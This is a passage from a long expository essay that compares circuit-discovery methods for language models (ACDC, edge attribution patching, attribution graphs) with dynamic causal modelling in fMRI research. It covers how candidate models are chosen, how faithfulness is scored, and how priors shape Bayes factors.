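3. Measure how much further this moves the predictions from the full model's. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
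4. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Move back to the next node and repeat until the search reaches the input.

ACDC runs the model again for every edge it tests, and GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. One IOI search with 50 sentences took 8 minutes on an NVIDIA A100 chip, but searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took hours. The 8-minute search found nine heads, all among Wang and colleagues' 26, but no negative name movers. With a much lower threshold, ACDC kept 443 edges and found negative heads, along with several heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported. Each removal affects later tests, so the order of testing can matter, as it did in one of the ACDC team's experiments.

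Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of each edge without testing it separately. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score an edge as:

score = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient

The gradient is how fast the output measure changes when the activation moves slightly from its value in the clean run. Suppose an edge carries the value 2 on the clean sentence and 5 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is −0.4. The estimated effect of patching is (5 − 2) × −0.4 = −1.2. Real activations are lists of numbers, so the calculation multiplies each number's difference by its own gradient and adds up the results.

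Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge, and the researcher keeps the edges with the largest scores. ACDC tests each edge once, so the number of tests grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, although Syed and colleagues describe its computation as growing exponentially.

The estimate assumes that the effect continues at the same rate from 2 to 5. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's estimates were about twice as large as the true effects and explained only 27% of the variation in them. They recommended using EAP to discard most edges and ACDC to test the rest. EAP also fails with KL divergence, whose gradient is zero before anything has changed.

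*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) addressed both problems by using EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. This method averages the gradient over several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs. If five blends gave gradients of −0.4, −0.4, −0.2, 0 and 0, the average would be −0.2 and the estimated effect −0.6. Hanna and colleagues found five blends sufficient, so EAP-IG takes up to five times as much compute as EAP. It was better than EAP at identifying the few edges that mattered most, though its estimates for individual edges were not consistently more accurate.

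### The faithfulness score

Researchers now usually express faithfulness as a proportion. Mueller and colleagues use this formula:

faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

Each score is a logit difference, and the baseline is the model with everything ablated. If the full model scores 3.5, the baseline 0.5 and the circuit 2.9, faithfulness is (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5), or 0.8.

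The baseline depends on how the sentences are corrupted. Replacing the second "Tom" with a third name gives the model little reason to prefer either Anna or Tom, so the baseline is near zero. If the two names' roles are swapped instead, the baseline might be −3.5, and a circuit with no preference between the names would then score 0.5.

Scores can also exceed 1. In the first example, a circuit that left out the negative heads might reach 4.1, giving a faithfulness of 1.2. Whether that is good depends on the purpose, so Mueller and colleagues use two summary measures. One rewards high performance, and the other penalises any distance from 1. Both combine scores from circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, so that neither depends on a single cut-off.

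Hanna and colleagues used a similar formula to compare methods on IOI. With logit difference as the measure, circuits built from actual patching soon passed 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6.

### Circuits of learned features

Attention heads and MLPs are large components that do many unrelated jobs, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore built circuits from learned features. The Anthropic team trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs while using few features at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, and about 235 of them were active on an average token.

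Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs produces a replacement model. For a smaller, 18-layer language model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The team excluded the easiest cases by selecting only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, also gives the 50% figure.

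To study one prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model. They copy the original model's attention patterns and add a correction at each layer for whatever the transcoder got wrong. These corrections force the outputs to match exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

An attribution graph maps the local replacement model's computation. Its nodes are the input tokens, active features, corrections and possible outputs. The weight of an edge is the source's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes the graph, typically removing about 90% of the nodes and reducing the behaviour explained by 20%. Researchers then label the features and group similar ones by hand.

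For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed one path estimating the size of the answer and another working out that it ends in 5. The team tested this by suppressing features in the original model. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. Suppressing the features for 9 produced 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92.

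Such tests are necessary because the graph describes a substitute for the original model. Across many pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of ablation in the original. The two models responded similarly one layer after an intervention but diverged more in later layers. The resemblance to DCM is an inference, but both methods read connections off a fitted model. With a language model, however, researchers can check the result by intervening on the original.

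Attribution graphs also take attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why the model attends where it does. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the prediction "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally" but not why the model attended to it. An attribution graph of the IOI circuit would presumably have the same gap, since the S-inhibition heads work by redirecting attention. Wang and colleagues explained the attention in that circuit but did not study the MLPs, which attribution graphs do explain.

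### Practice in 2026

Anthropic released tools for making these graphs in May 2025. Its announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), says the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps. Training a transcoder has since become manageable for outside groups. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports doing so for Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, in 17 hours on eight H100 chips. Some papers also report how well the replacement model performs. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for the smallest model matched the original's top choice on 98.7% of tokens. This figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 50%, which came from deliberately uncertain prompts.

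Researchers still use gradient methods to find circuits of heads, MLPs and neurons. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied EAP-IG to five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including IOI. For each of 1,000 examples, they kept the highest-scoring 10% of components, and they defined the task's circuit as the components kept in at least half the examples. These circuits were consistent, covering a median of 88.6% of the components kept for each example. But ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but covered a median of just 3.9% of the neurons kept for each example.

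Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. For the same task, the circuits found by relevance patching and EAP-IG had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

Newer methods are meant to fix particular weaknesses of earlier ones. In *IBCircuit*, Bian, Niu and colleagues (2026) find the whole circuit through a single optimisation, without designing corrupted sentences for each task. They report circuits on IOI that are smaller and more faithful than those found by recent alternatives. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) accounts for interactions between components, which matter when one head can compensate for another.

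### Choices left to the researcher

Whichever method they use, researchers have to decide:

- which behaviour to study, and which sentences represent it
- how to measure the output, for example by logit difference, KL divergence or the probability of one token
- whether the units are heads, MLPs, neurons or learned features, and whether to select nodes or edges
- which parts of the model to leave intact or hold fixed
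- what to put in place of the parts they remove
- how to search, and where to set the threshold, circuit size or degree of pruning
- whether to explain one prompt or combine many, and how to combine them
- which tests the circuit must pass, and what score is good enough
- what to call each part, and how much evidence a claimed role needs

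## What goes wrong when the researcher chooses the candidates?

The invented experiment with V1 and V5 compared three models, out of 16,384 that were possible. Aranyi, Nagy and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Network Search Algorithms Developed for Dynamic Causal Modeling*, give a formula for the number of models, N, that n regions and i experimental inputs allow:

log₂N = (n² − n) + i·n² + i·n

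The formula treats each parameter as a switch that is either on or off. The first term counts the baseline connections between different regions, leaving out self-connections because they are always on. The second counts the connections that each input could change, and the third counts the regions that each input could drive directly. For two regions and two inputs, that makes 2 + 8 + 4 = 14 switches, and 2¹⁴ is 16,384. The number grows quickly:

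| Regions | Models with one input | Models with two inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 16,384 |
| 3 | 262,144 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | 4.3 billion | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 5 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 | 4.7 × 10²¹ | 2.1 × 10³⁴ |

Colombo and Weinberger give a much lower figure for five regions, in the tens of thousands. That is about right for wiring diagrams without loops, but DCM allows loops, and each model must also specify which regions receive the inputs.

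Published studies typically compared fewer than 15 of the possible models, and some fitted only one, according to *Dynamic causal modelling of effective connectivity from fMRI*, the 2010 study of Parkinson's disease. The researchers in that study modelled four brain regions involved in movement and estimated that about 10 billion models were possible, most of them implausible. They compared 48, or about one in 200 million.

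A comparison can rank only the models that researchers include. In the Parkinson's study, the best-scoring model for healthy volunteers was one in which choosing an action strengthened the connections between the prefrontal cortex and the pre-supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements. For patients off their medication, it was one in which the choice affected the connections between the prefrontal cortex and the lateral premotor cortex. The researchers could detect this difference because both models were among the 48 they compared. Without the second model, another would have scored highest for those patients, and the scores would not have shown that a better one was missing.

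### The dispute of 2012 and 2013

In 2012, Lohmann, Erfurth and colleagues started a debate about the validity of DCM. Their critique argued that the number of possible models explodes, that the procedure for selecting among them may not be valid, and that researchers have trouble validating the models they select. Friston, Daunizeau and Stephan (2013) replied in *Model selection and gobbledygook*, and Breakspear published a separate commentary. In *Response to commentaries on our paper*, Lohmann, Erfurth and colleagues (2013) called the debate "long overdue".

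Other neuroscientists took up the argument on Facebook, and Poldrack (2013) reproduced the thread in a blog post, *A discussion of causal inference on fMRI data*. Poldrack thought the critique set out many of the problems well and was unimpressed by the reply. Tal Yarkoni, another critic of DCM, was most concerned by the critique's simulations. Yarkoni said they showed that DCM could not reliably tell plausible families of models from wildly implausible ones, and that random models could have higher model evidence than sensible ones.

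Micah Allen, who used DCM, defended it. He recalled Friston's team replying that the simulations were based on a misunderstanding of model selection, which treats all the candidates as equally probable at the start. A researcher who considers a model obviously implausible should give it a lower prior probability, and it will then lose the comparison.

This is sound statistics, but it means that the scan alone may not rule out an implausible model, and the researcher has to rely partly on judgement. *Disentangling causal webs in the brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging*, a review of methods, describes the model space as a prior over models. Leaving a model off the list amounts to giving it a probability of zero. With four regions and one input, a researcher who compares 15 models has given a probability of zero to the other 4.3 billion possible models.

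Yarkoni replied that if DCM can't separate plausible models from absurd ones, there is little reason to trust it to choose between two plausible ones, which ought to be harder. This argument is strong but not conclusive, because an absurd model might happen to predict nearly the same signals as a sensible one, while two sensible models predict different signals. Still, if absurd models can win the comparison, winning makes a model little more plausible than it was before the scan.

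Allen also passed on a warning from Friston that a larger model space dilutes the result. Suppose one model's log evidence is 3 higher than that of every rival, and all the models start with equal probability. Its posterior probability is 95% against one rival, 50% against 20, and 2% against 1,000, although its Bayes factor against each rival is still 20. Researchers therefore can't solve the problem of a short list just by making it longer.

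### Does it matter if the winner fits poorly?

The participants in Poldrack's discussion also disagreed about whether a model that explains very little of the signal is worth reporting if it beats its rivals. Poldrack understood Friston's team to be saying that it is, even if the model explains only 0.1% of the variance. He called this "mathematically correct but scientifically wrongheaded", and said his own group had soon given up on DCM because the models generally fitted so badly.

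Allen replied that the free energy already accounts for fit, and quoted an example from the reply by Friston's team in which the data are pure noise. A good model should then find no signal, and should have higher evidence than a model that fits the noise. Allen thought that Poldrack's experiments, which used brief events in quick succession, might have been poorly suited to DCM. Allen's own fMRI models explained only about 6 to 12% of the variance, compared with 20 to 60% for experiments better suited to the method. But Allen accepted the critics' practical point that, although DCM's software could report the fit, there were no guidelines for deciding when a fit was bad enough to reject the analysis.

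With a lot of data, a large Bayes factor can favor one model even when all the candidates fit badly. Stephan and colleagues wrote in 2010 that a large Bayes factor indicates that the models fit well enough for a meaningful comparison, because it is usually hard to show that one candidate is better when they all fit badly. But suppose there are 1,000 independent measurements, and one model explains 0.1% of the variance while its rival explains 1.1%. The rival's log likelihood is then higher by about 5, which gives a Bayes factor of about 150 before any penalty for complexity. That is strong evidence by the usual conventions, even though neither model explains much of the recorded data.

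Whether it matters that the winning model explains little of the signal depends on the claim. If a researcher wants to know whether attention changes a connection, a small effect could be real and interesting even when most of the signal comes from something else. But a model that leaves 99% of the signal unexplained shouldn't be called the mechanism behind a task. *Disentangling causal webs* recommends including a null model, in which all the parameters of interest are zero, and checking how much variance the winning model explains. Comparison with the null model can show whether the proposed connections are better than none, but not whether connections that nobody proposed would have been better still.

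### Yarkoni's test

Allen argued in Poldrack's discussion that researchers are responsible for choosing a sensible model space, because it is the hypothesis they are testing. Yarkoni doubted that they could do this well. Researchers often include the regions that pass a statistical threshold in an earlier analysis, and the number that pass depends on how many people they scanned, because larger samples make weaker effects detectable. Yarkoni guessed that a study that found six regions might have found 15 with twice as many volunteers, or four with half as many.

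Yarkoni proposed a test for a model like Allen's, which had six or seven regions. The researcher would repeat the analysis with some regions removed, with regions added that had narrowly missed the threshold, and with regions defined by different statistical criteria, randomly varying the connections in each case. The preferred model should fit markedly better than these alternatives, or any that fit better should support the same theoretical conclusion.

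Allen welcomed the idea and suggested trying it on about 500 publicly available scans of people performing movements, but wasn't sure it would teach anyone much beyond that different analyses give different results. Allen also pointed out that DCM for fMRI can't compare models fitted to different regions. Only the random connections can therefore be scored directly against the original model. For the other variations, the researcher would have to compare conclusions instead of scores, such as whether attention strengthens the same connection each time. This test is weaker but still informative, because a conclusion that reverses when the threshold moves slightly deserves little confidence.

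### Choosing candidates systematically

Stephan and colleagues advise listing the ways plausible models could differ and then varying them systematically. The 48 models in the Parkinson's study varied systematically in this way, combining six versions of the basic wiring and inputs with eight patterns of connections that choosing an action could affect. Another option is to derive the priors from anatomical measurements, using a formula whose settings generate a range of models. Stephan and colleagues also advise comparing all the candidates in one step, because a series of comparisons on overlapping lists can give confusing results.

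Readers can see from a grid which possibilities the researcher considered, but not whether a dimension is missing. *Disentangling causal webs* notes that for a new kind of experiment, there may be no earlier study on which to base the model space.

Adding even a reasonable model can change which of the existing candidates ranks first. Penny, Stephan and colleagues (2010) explain in *Comparing Families of Dynamic Causal Models* that this depends on how the researcher combines data from different volunteers. A single addition can reverse the order of the best and second-best models in a random-effects analysis, but it never changes the order of existing candidates in a fixed-effects analysis.

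Adding a candidate model can change which model comes first by splitting the vote, as in an election. Suppose that model A best explains the scans of 11 volunteers and model B best explains those of nine. The researcher then adds model C, a slight variation on A that explains six of the 11 scans better than A does. A now has five volunteers, B has nine and C has six, so B comes first even though the scans haven't changed.

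Penny and colleagues solve this with family-level inference, which compares families of models instead of single models. If attention strengthens a connection in A and C but not in B, the family containing A and C leads 11 to nine, as before.

When families differ in size, giving every model the same starting probability favors the larger family. The three models of V1 and V5 had free energies of −125, −128 and −127, and attention strengthens the connection in the first and third but not in the second. If all three models start with equal probability, the family with the strengthened connection starts with two thirds of the total and ends with 96%. Penny and colleagues recommend giving the families equal starting probability instead, which reduces the final probability to 92%.

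They say family-level results do not depend on the set of models compared. That is true of a split vote like the one above, but a family's membership can still affect its score. If someone added eight models that fit the data very poorly to the family with the strengthened connection, those eight would receive most of the family's starting probability. Its final probability would be about 70% instead of 92%, although its two good models would be unchanged. Researchers therefore still have to justify the members of each family. Every family also shares the same set of regions.

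### Scoring thousands of models from one fit

Bayesian model reduction spares researchers from writing a short list, because it scores every smaller version of a single fitted model. Friston and Penny (2011), in *Post hoc Bayesian model selection*, derived the calculation from the fact that a connection fixed at zero is the same as a connection with an extremely narrow prior around zero. Each smaller model is therefore the full model with different priors. When only one connection is switched off, the result is simple:

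evidence without it / evidence with it = posterior density at zero / prior density at zero

If a connection strength of zero is more probable after the scan than before it, the model is better without the connection. Suppose a connection has a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.125 Hz, and the full model estimates it at 0.05 Hz with a standard deviation of 0.05 Hz. The probability density at zero is then 1.5 times as high after the scan as before, which slightly favours removing the connection. If the estimate were 0.2 Hz with the same standard deviation, the evidence would favour keeping the connection by about 1,200 to 1.

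Friston and Penny demonstrated the method on an artificial regression problem. They added eight random variables to the four that had generated the data, and looked for the best combination. The computer scored all 4,096 possible combinations in under a second.

The speed depends on some assumptions. Rosa, Friston and Penny (2012), in *Post-hoc selection of dynamic causal models*, point out that the calculation assumes the same level of noise in every model, whereas separate fits estimate the noise for each model. The method is exact for linear models, but most versions of DCM for fMRI are not linear. Nine years later, Aranyi and colleagues thought it was still unclear how well the method works with nonlinear parts of DCM, such as its model of blood flow.

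Bayesian model reduction is faster than fitting each model separately, and it also makes the comparison fairer because it scores every model from the same fit of the full model. When models are fitted separately, some may get stuck on poor solutions and lose for that reason alone. But if the full model's fit is poor, all the scores are affected. *Adiabatic dynamic causal modelling* describes it as normal practice to start with too many parameters and prune them, and suggests that large models can be less likely to get stuck because the search has more directions in which to move away from a poor solution.

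Seghier and Friston (2013) note in *Network discovery with large DCMs* that the number of connections grows with the square of the number of regions, and that the estimates in large models become heavily dependent on one another. They constrained the connections using a small number of patterns taken from functional connectivity. This makes large models manageable, but correlations between regions then help determine which influences the model can detect.

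A wide search may also select too many connections. *There’s no such thing as a ‘true’ model* reports simulations of electrical brain recordings in which the experimental condition changed only a few connections, yet the comparison favored models in which it changed more. The paper attributes this to the form of the complexity penalty, so a longer list of candidates would not fix it.

### Fitting all 65,536 models

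Aranyi and colleagues used the word-and-picture experiment from Zeidman and colleagues' guide, with four frontal regions and three inputs. The formula gives 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, possible models. The team reduced this to 65,536 by fixing which input drove the regions and allowing only the connections in the guide's full model. They then fitted each model separately to the scans of ten people, 655,360 fits in all. To do this, they rewrote DCM to run faster and rented four virtual machines with 48 processor cores each.

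Because they knew the best model for each person, they could check whether faster methods found it. They tested three search algorithms that change a model's connections step by step and keep the improvements. For individuals, these searches often did better than Bayesian model reduction, but the two approaches were about equally good at recovering the features shared by the winning family. The team still recommended Bayesian model reduction for group analyses that use parametric empirical Bayes.

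For this one experiment, the study replaced the short list with a complete one, which covered the part of Yarkoni's test that varies the connections. But the list was complete only within restrictions that excluded about 7 × 10¹⁶ models for every one included, and all the models had the same four regions.

Aranyi and colleagues were also wary of large searches. A search usually treats every model as equally likely, although some are far more plausible. With so many candidates, one may fit the noise. If the researcher started without a hypothesis, the result is hard to interpret and unlikely to recur in other people. They suggested using searches to find the properties of the winning family of models instead of relying on a single winning model.

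Researchers now have reasonable answers to the complaint that they compare too few wiring diagrams, but no comparable answer to the complaint about how they choose regions. *Disentangling causal webs* explains that leaving out a region can hide a common cause, while adding regions multiplies the parameters and the possible models. Simulations suggest that choosing regions badly can seriously distort the results.

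### How many circuits are there to choose from?

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, possible sets of heads. Even if we knew that the indirect-object circuit had exactly 26 heads, there would be about 3 × 10²⁸ sets of that size. If a circuit is instead defined by which of the model's roughly 32,000 edges it keeps, the number of possible circuits has more than 9,000 digits.

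Circuit researchers have rarely dealt with this by writing a short list of candidates. Wang and colleagues traced effects backwards from the output and kept whichever heads mattered. ACDC starts with the full graph and tests one edge at a time, much as some DCM searches start with a fully connected model and remove parameters. Edge attribution patching resembles Bayesian model reduction because both use one analysis of the full system to estimate the effect of removing different parts. These parallels are inferences from how the methods work.

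Bayesian model reduction uses the estimated dependencies between connections, so it can detect when either of two connections can be removed but not both. Attribution patching scores each edge separately, so selecting the highest-scoring edges can miss a pair that back each other up. However, a circuit researcher can run the selected circuit and measure what was lost. The closest equivalent in DCM is to fit the smaller model separately, which checks the calculation without testing the brain itself.

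Automated searches thus consider a much wider range of candidates than the handful of models in a typical early DCM study. However, even the widest search takes place within limits that the researcher sets:

- **The task and the prompts.** Wang and colleagues' sentences came from 15 templates. A head that matters only in other kinds of sentence had no opportunity to enter the circuit.
- **The components.** They left every MLP in place, so no candidate could exclude one. Treating the model's 12 MLPs as optional would have multiplied the number of candidates by 4,096.
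- **The search rule.** ACDC's circuits depended heavily on the threshold, and the order in which it tested edges could also matter.

DCM has similar limits in its experimental inputs, regions and search method. The most important difference comes after the search. In DCM, a model's evidence means little until the researcher compares it with another model's, whereas a circuit researcher can report one circuit and its faithfulness. Papers seldom compare that circuit with serious alternatives. Benchmarks compare many circuits, but mostly to see which search method scores higher on average.

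Faithfulness is an absolute standard, but researchers still need to compare rival circuits. A score of 87% shows that a circuit preserves most of the behaviour, but not whether a different set of 26 heads would reach 90%. Wang and colleagues' simpler circuit was more faithful than the one they proposed. Very different circuits can sometimes perform equally well, in which case a search that returns one of them doesn't reveal the others.

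### Are components like brain regions?

Choosing heads, neurons or features resembles choosing brain regions, but circuit researchers have some advantages. The model's design fixes a head's boundaries, so they don't depend on a statistical threshold or sample size. Circuit researchers can also search all the heads, whereas researchers using standard DCM must first choose a few regions.

Unlike researchers using DCM for fMRI, circuit researchers can also compare different choices of components. A language model's output stays the same whether the researcher describes the computation in terms of heads or neurons. The researcher could ablate everything outside a circuit of heads, do the same for a circuit of neurons, and compare the two circuits' faithfulness on the same prompts. This resembles DCM for EEG, a method that records electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Stephan and colleagues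 explain that the sensor data stay the same however many regions a model contains, so researchers can use the evidence to choose the number of regions. The parallel with circuits is an inference, and circuit sizes are hard to compare because a circuit with 5% of the heads and one with 5% of the neurons are not equally simple.

A component omitted from a language model circuit is also easier to notice than a region omitted from a brain connectivity model. If a circuit leaves out a head that matters, ablating everything outside the circuit will usually damage the output. But this check won't reveal the omission of a component that the researcher leaves running. The indirect-object study left the MLPs running, so they could contribute a great deal to the output without lowering the circuit's score.

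Learned features are more like brain regions, since researchers have to construct them. A transcoder of a different size, or one trained with different settings, could divide the model's activity into different features, which would give the graph different nodes. Yarkoni's question about thresholds then applies almost unchanged: would the explanation still hold if researchers drew the boundaries in another reasonable way?

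The first charge is therefore weaker against circuits than against DCM if it concerns only the list of components, because most circuit searches don't begin with a few chosen components and an experiment can show when the chosen parts are insufficient. The charge is stronger against circuits when it concerns the explanation of what the components do. A DCM study that compares models, even just a few, specifies rival mechanisms and tests them against each other. In circuit research, the search usually produces the components and the researcher then works out an explanation for them. Researchers tested the name movers separately, but they never compared the circuit's overall mechanism with, say, four other written accounts of how the same 26 heads might find the right name. There are fewer such accounts than there are subsets of heads, and no algorithm yet generates them routinely, so the researcher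 still chooses the candidates and often chooses only one.

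## How far does the winning score depend on earlier assumptions?

Even after a researcher has chosen the candidate models, their scores depend on assumptions made before the analysis. In DCM, the most important of these are the priors on connection strengths. With plenty of data, a prior has little effect on a connection's estimated strength, but it can still have a large effect on the comparison between models with and without that connection.

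### One connection under three priors

Suppose the estimated strength of a connection is b = 0.3 Hz, with a standard error of s = 0.1 Hz. One model fixes the connection at zero, and the other gives it a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

If the true strength is zero, only noise moves the estimate away from zero, so its variance is s². Under the other model the true strength varies too, which raises the variance to s² + σ². Each model's evidence is the height of its bell curve at b. Dividing one height by the other gives the Bayes factor for the connection:

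BF = √(s² / (s² + σ²)) × exp[(b²/2) × (1/s² − 1/(s² + σ²))]

The exponential term raises the second model's score because the model allows strengths close to the estimate, while the square root lowers the score because the model also allows many strengths that turned out to be wrong.

| Prior standard deviation | Square root | Exponential | Bayes factor | Estimate after applying the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
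| 0.3 | 0.316 | 57.4 | 18 | 0.270 |
| 1 | 0.0995 | 86.1 | 8.6 | 0.297 |
| 10 | 0.0100 | 90.0 | 0.9 | 0.300 |

The data are the same in every row, and the estimated strength hardly changes. But as the prior widens, the Bayes factor falls from 18 in favour of the connection to slightly against it, and it would continue towards zero with a still wider prior. Statisticians call this the Lindley–Bartlett effect, after Dennis Lindley and Maurice Bartlett, who wrote about it in 1957. A researcher who picks a very wide prior to stay neutral therefore favours the model without the connection.

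More data would not close the gap between the rows. With four times as much data and the same estimate, the standard error would be 0.05, and the Bayes factor would be about 6.6 million under the narrowest prior and 330,000 under the widest. Both figures would leave little doubt about the connection, but they would still differ by a factor of 20. The prior therefore matters most when the evidence is borderline. If an estimate of 0.003 had a standard error of 0.001, a significance test would reject zero (p = 0.003), while a prior with a standard deviation of 1 would give odds of 11 to 1 against the connection.

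A very narrow prior doesn't help either. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the two models make almost the same predictions, and the Bayes factor is 1.04. The highest Bayes factor that any bell-curve prior centred on zero can give for the original connection is 18.2, at a standard deviation of about 0.28.

### Are the priors part of the hypothesis?

Nobody would use a standard deviation of 10 in DCM, but the default priors have changed. Penny (2012), in *Comparing Dynamic Causal Models using AIC, BIC and Free Energy*, used a version of the software that set 0.5 for connections between regions in a three-region model and 2 for the effects of experimental conditions on them. The 2019 guide by Zeidman and colleagues gives 0.125 and 1. For the invented connection, going from 0.5 to 0.125 lowers the Bayes factor from about 15 to 10, which would not change anyone's conclusion. The effect is larger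 when models differ by many parameters. Doubling the width of a prior adds about 0.7 to the complexity penalty for each parameter that the data determine precisely. If one model has ten more such parameters than another, doubling the width of their priors changes the Bayes factor by a factor of about 1,000.

Bayesians usually reply that the prior is part of the hypothesis. "V1 influences V5" does not predict anything definite until someone says how strong the influence might be. A researcher who expects a strength of a few tenths of a hertz and one who thinks 10 Hz is quite likely make different predictions, and we can use the data to compare them. In the example, the data are 20 times as probable under the narrowest prior as under the widest.

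This reply is right about the logic, but it leaves the researcher with the same decision in another form. Someone unsure which of the three priors to use could weight them equally, which makes the Bayes factor for the connection 9.2. Adding a fourth prior with a standard deviation of 100 lowers it to 6.9. The result therefore depends on which priors are listed, although less than it depended on the choice of a single prior. The researcher could instead estimate the prior's width from the data, a method called empirical Bayes. With only one connection, this always selects the width that suits that connection best, here 0.28. It works better when many connections or volunteers share the same prior, because no single estimate can then determine the width. For this reason, Penny recommended empirical Bayes for future work on DCM.

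The reply also holds only if the prior expresses what the researcher believes, and often it doesn't. Penny explains that the software's designers chose the priors on baseline connections to keep the simulated activity stable, and chose others to make the simulated scans about as noisy as real ones. Those are sensible reasons, but a researcher who accepts the defaults hasn't stated a belief about how strongly V1 might influence V5.

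### Different ways of calculating the score

Concern about priors influenced how DCM researchers scored models in the first place. In 2004, Penny and colleagues proposed accepting a winner only if two simpler criteria both favoured it by more than 3 log units. These were Akaike's information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For p parameters and N data points, Penny defines them as:

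AIC = accuracy − p

BIC = accuracy − (p/2) log N

AIC and BIC don't include a prior width, but each still penalizes an added connection. Including the invented connection improves accuracy by 4.5. With 488 data points, the Bayes factors in favor of including it are about 33 under AIC and 4 under BIC. Switching to BIC has the same effect here as using a prior with a standard deviation of 2.2, although nobody chose that prior for this connection.

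Penny compared both criteria with the free energy on simulated scans. The simulations used three regions from a study of speech and two models. The models were the same except that, in the larger one, intelligible speech also changed the connection between two regions in the temporal lobe. When the data came from the larger model, only the free energy identified it.

The smaller model fitted almost as well because another connection rose from about 0.3 to about 1.5, which made up for the missing effect. Under a prior with a standard deviation of 0.5, a strength of 1.5 adds 4.5 to the complexity, while 0.3 adds only 0.18. AIC and BIC penalize every parameter equally, whatever its value, so their scores did not reflect this difference. The larger model's lead therefore depended mostly on the prior. If the prior's standard deviation had been 1 and the fitted strengths had stayed the same, this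 part of the lead would have shrunk from 4.3 log units to 1.1, or from a Bayes factor of about 75 to about 3.

The free energy also had an advantage it would not have with a real brain, because Penny drew the effects of speech from the same prior that the free energy assumes, keeping only their size. The result is good evidence that the free energy works when its priors are right. On the real scan that inspired the simulations, the two models differed by only 0.11 log units. In simulations where the smaller model was true, the free energy difference reached 3 only when the signal-to-noise ratio was 50 times that of the real scan.

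Even with fixed priors, the method of approximation can matter. *An introduction to thermodynamic integration and application to dynamic causal models* compares DCM's usual method with a slower one based on random sampling. Thermodynamic integration starts from the prior and gradually gives the data more weight, from β = 0 to β = 1. At each step it samples parameter values and averages the log probability of the data. The log evidence is the area under the resulting curve:

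log p(y|m) = ∫₀¹ E_β[log p(y|θ, m)] dβ

Given enough samples, this converges on the right answer without assuming that the posterior is a bell curve.

On 200 simulated scans, 40 from each of five models, the usual method picked the right model 199 times and thermodynamic integration 198 times. The researchers then analysed a real and much-studied scan of a volunteer attending to moving dots. They compared four models of how attention affects V5. The winner was a nonlinear model, in which activity in one region changes the connection between two others. Every method ranked the four models in the same order, but the winner's lead over the runner-up varied enormously:

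| Calculation | Lead in log units | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method in 2008, with different priors and a different way of solving the equations | 8.0 | 3,000 |
| Usual method in 2021 | 1.8 | 6 |
| Thermodynamic integration | 28.7 | about 3 trillion |

The 2021 version of the usual method would have left the question open under the convention that a lead of 3 is strong evidence. When the team restarted it from ten random points, its scores also varied much more than those from thermodynamic integration, which suggests that it was getting stuck on poor solutions. A DCM study that reports only which model won may therefore be more reliable than one that also stresses the margin. Better sampling only computes the evidence for a given set of priors more accurately, so it does not make the priors matter less.

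### An assumption about blood flow

DCM also assumes a certain form for the blood response. After the BOLD signal peaks, it usually dips below its starting level before recovering. In the online discussion that Poldrack reproduced, Daniel Handwerker, another fMRI researcher, described a small analysis from a commentary published in 2012, in which a modest and believable difference in the size of this dip reversed the direction of influence that DCM inferred.

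Handwerker called it "a bit of a toy analysis", and it can't show how often such reversals happen in published studies. But one realistic case is enough to show that the blood-flow model can determine the answer to the question DCM is supposed to settle.

Allen replied that researchers can swap in another model of the blood response and see which model has more evidence. *Comparing hemodynamic models with DCM* (2007) had already made such a comparison. Allen added that DCM copes well with timing differences of up to two seconds. Handwerker answered that the blood response varies a great deal across the brain and that no existing model captures this variation. Handwerker also said that being able to build a better model later does little to raise confidence in studies that used the current one.

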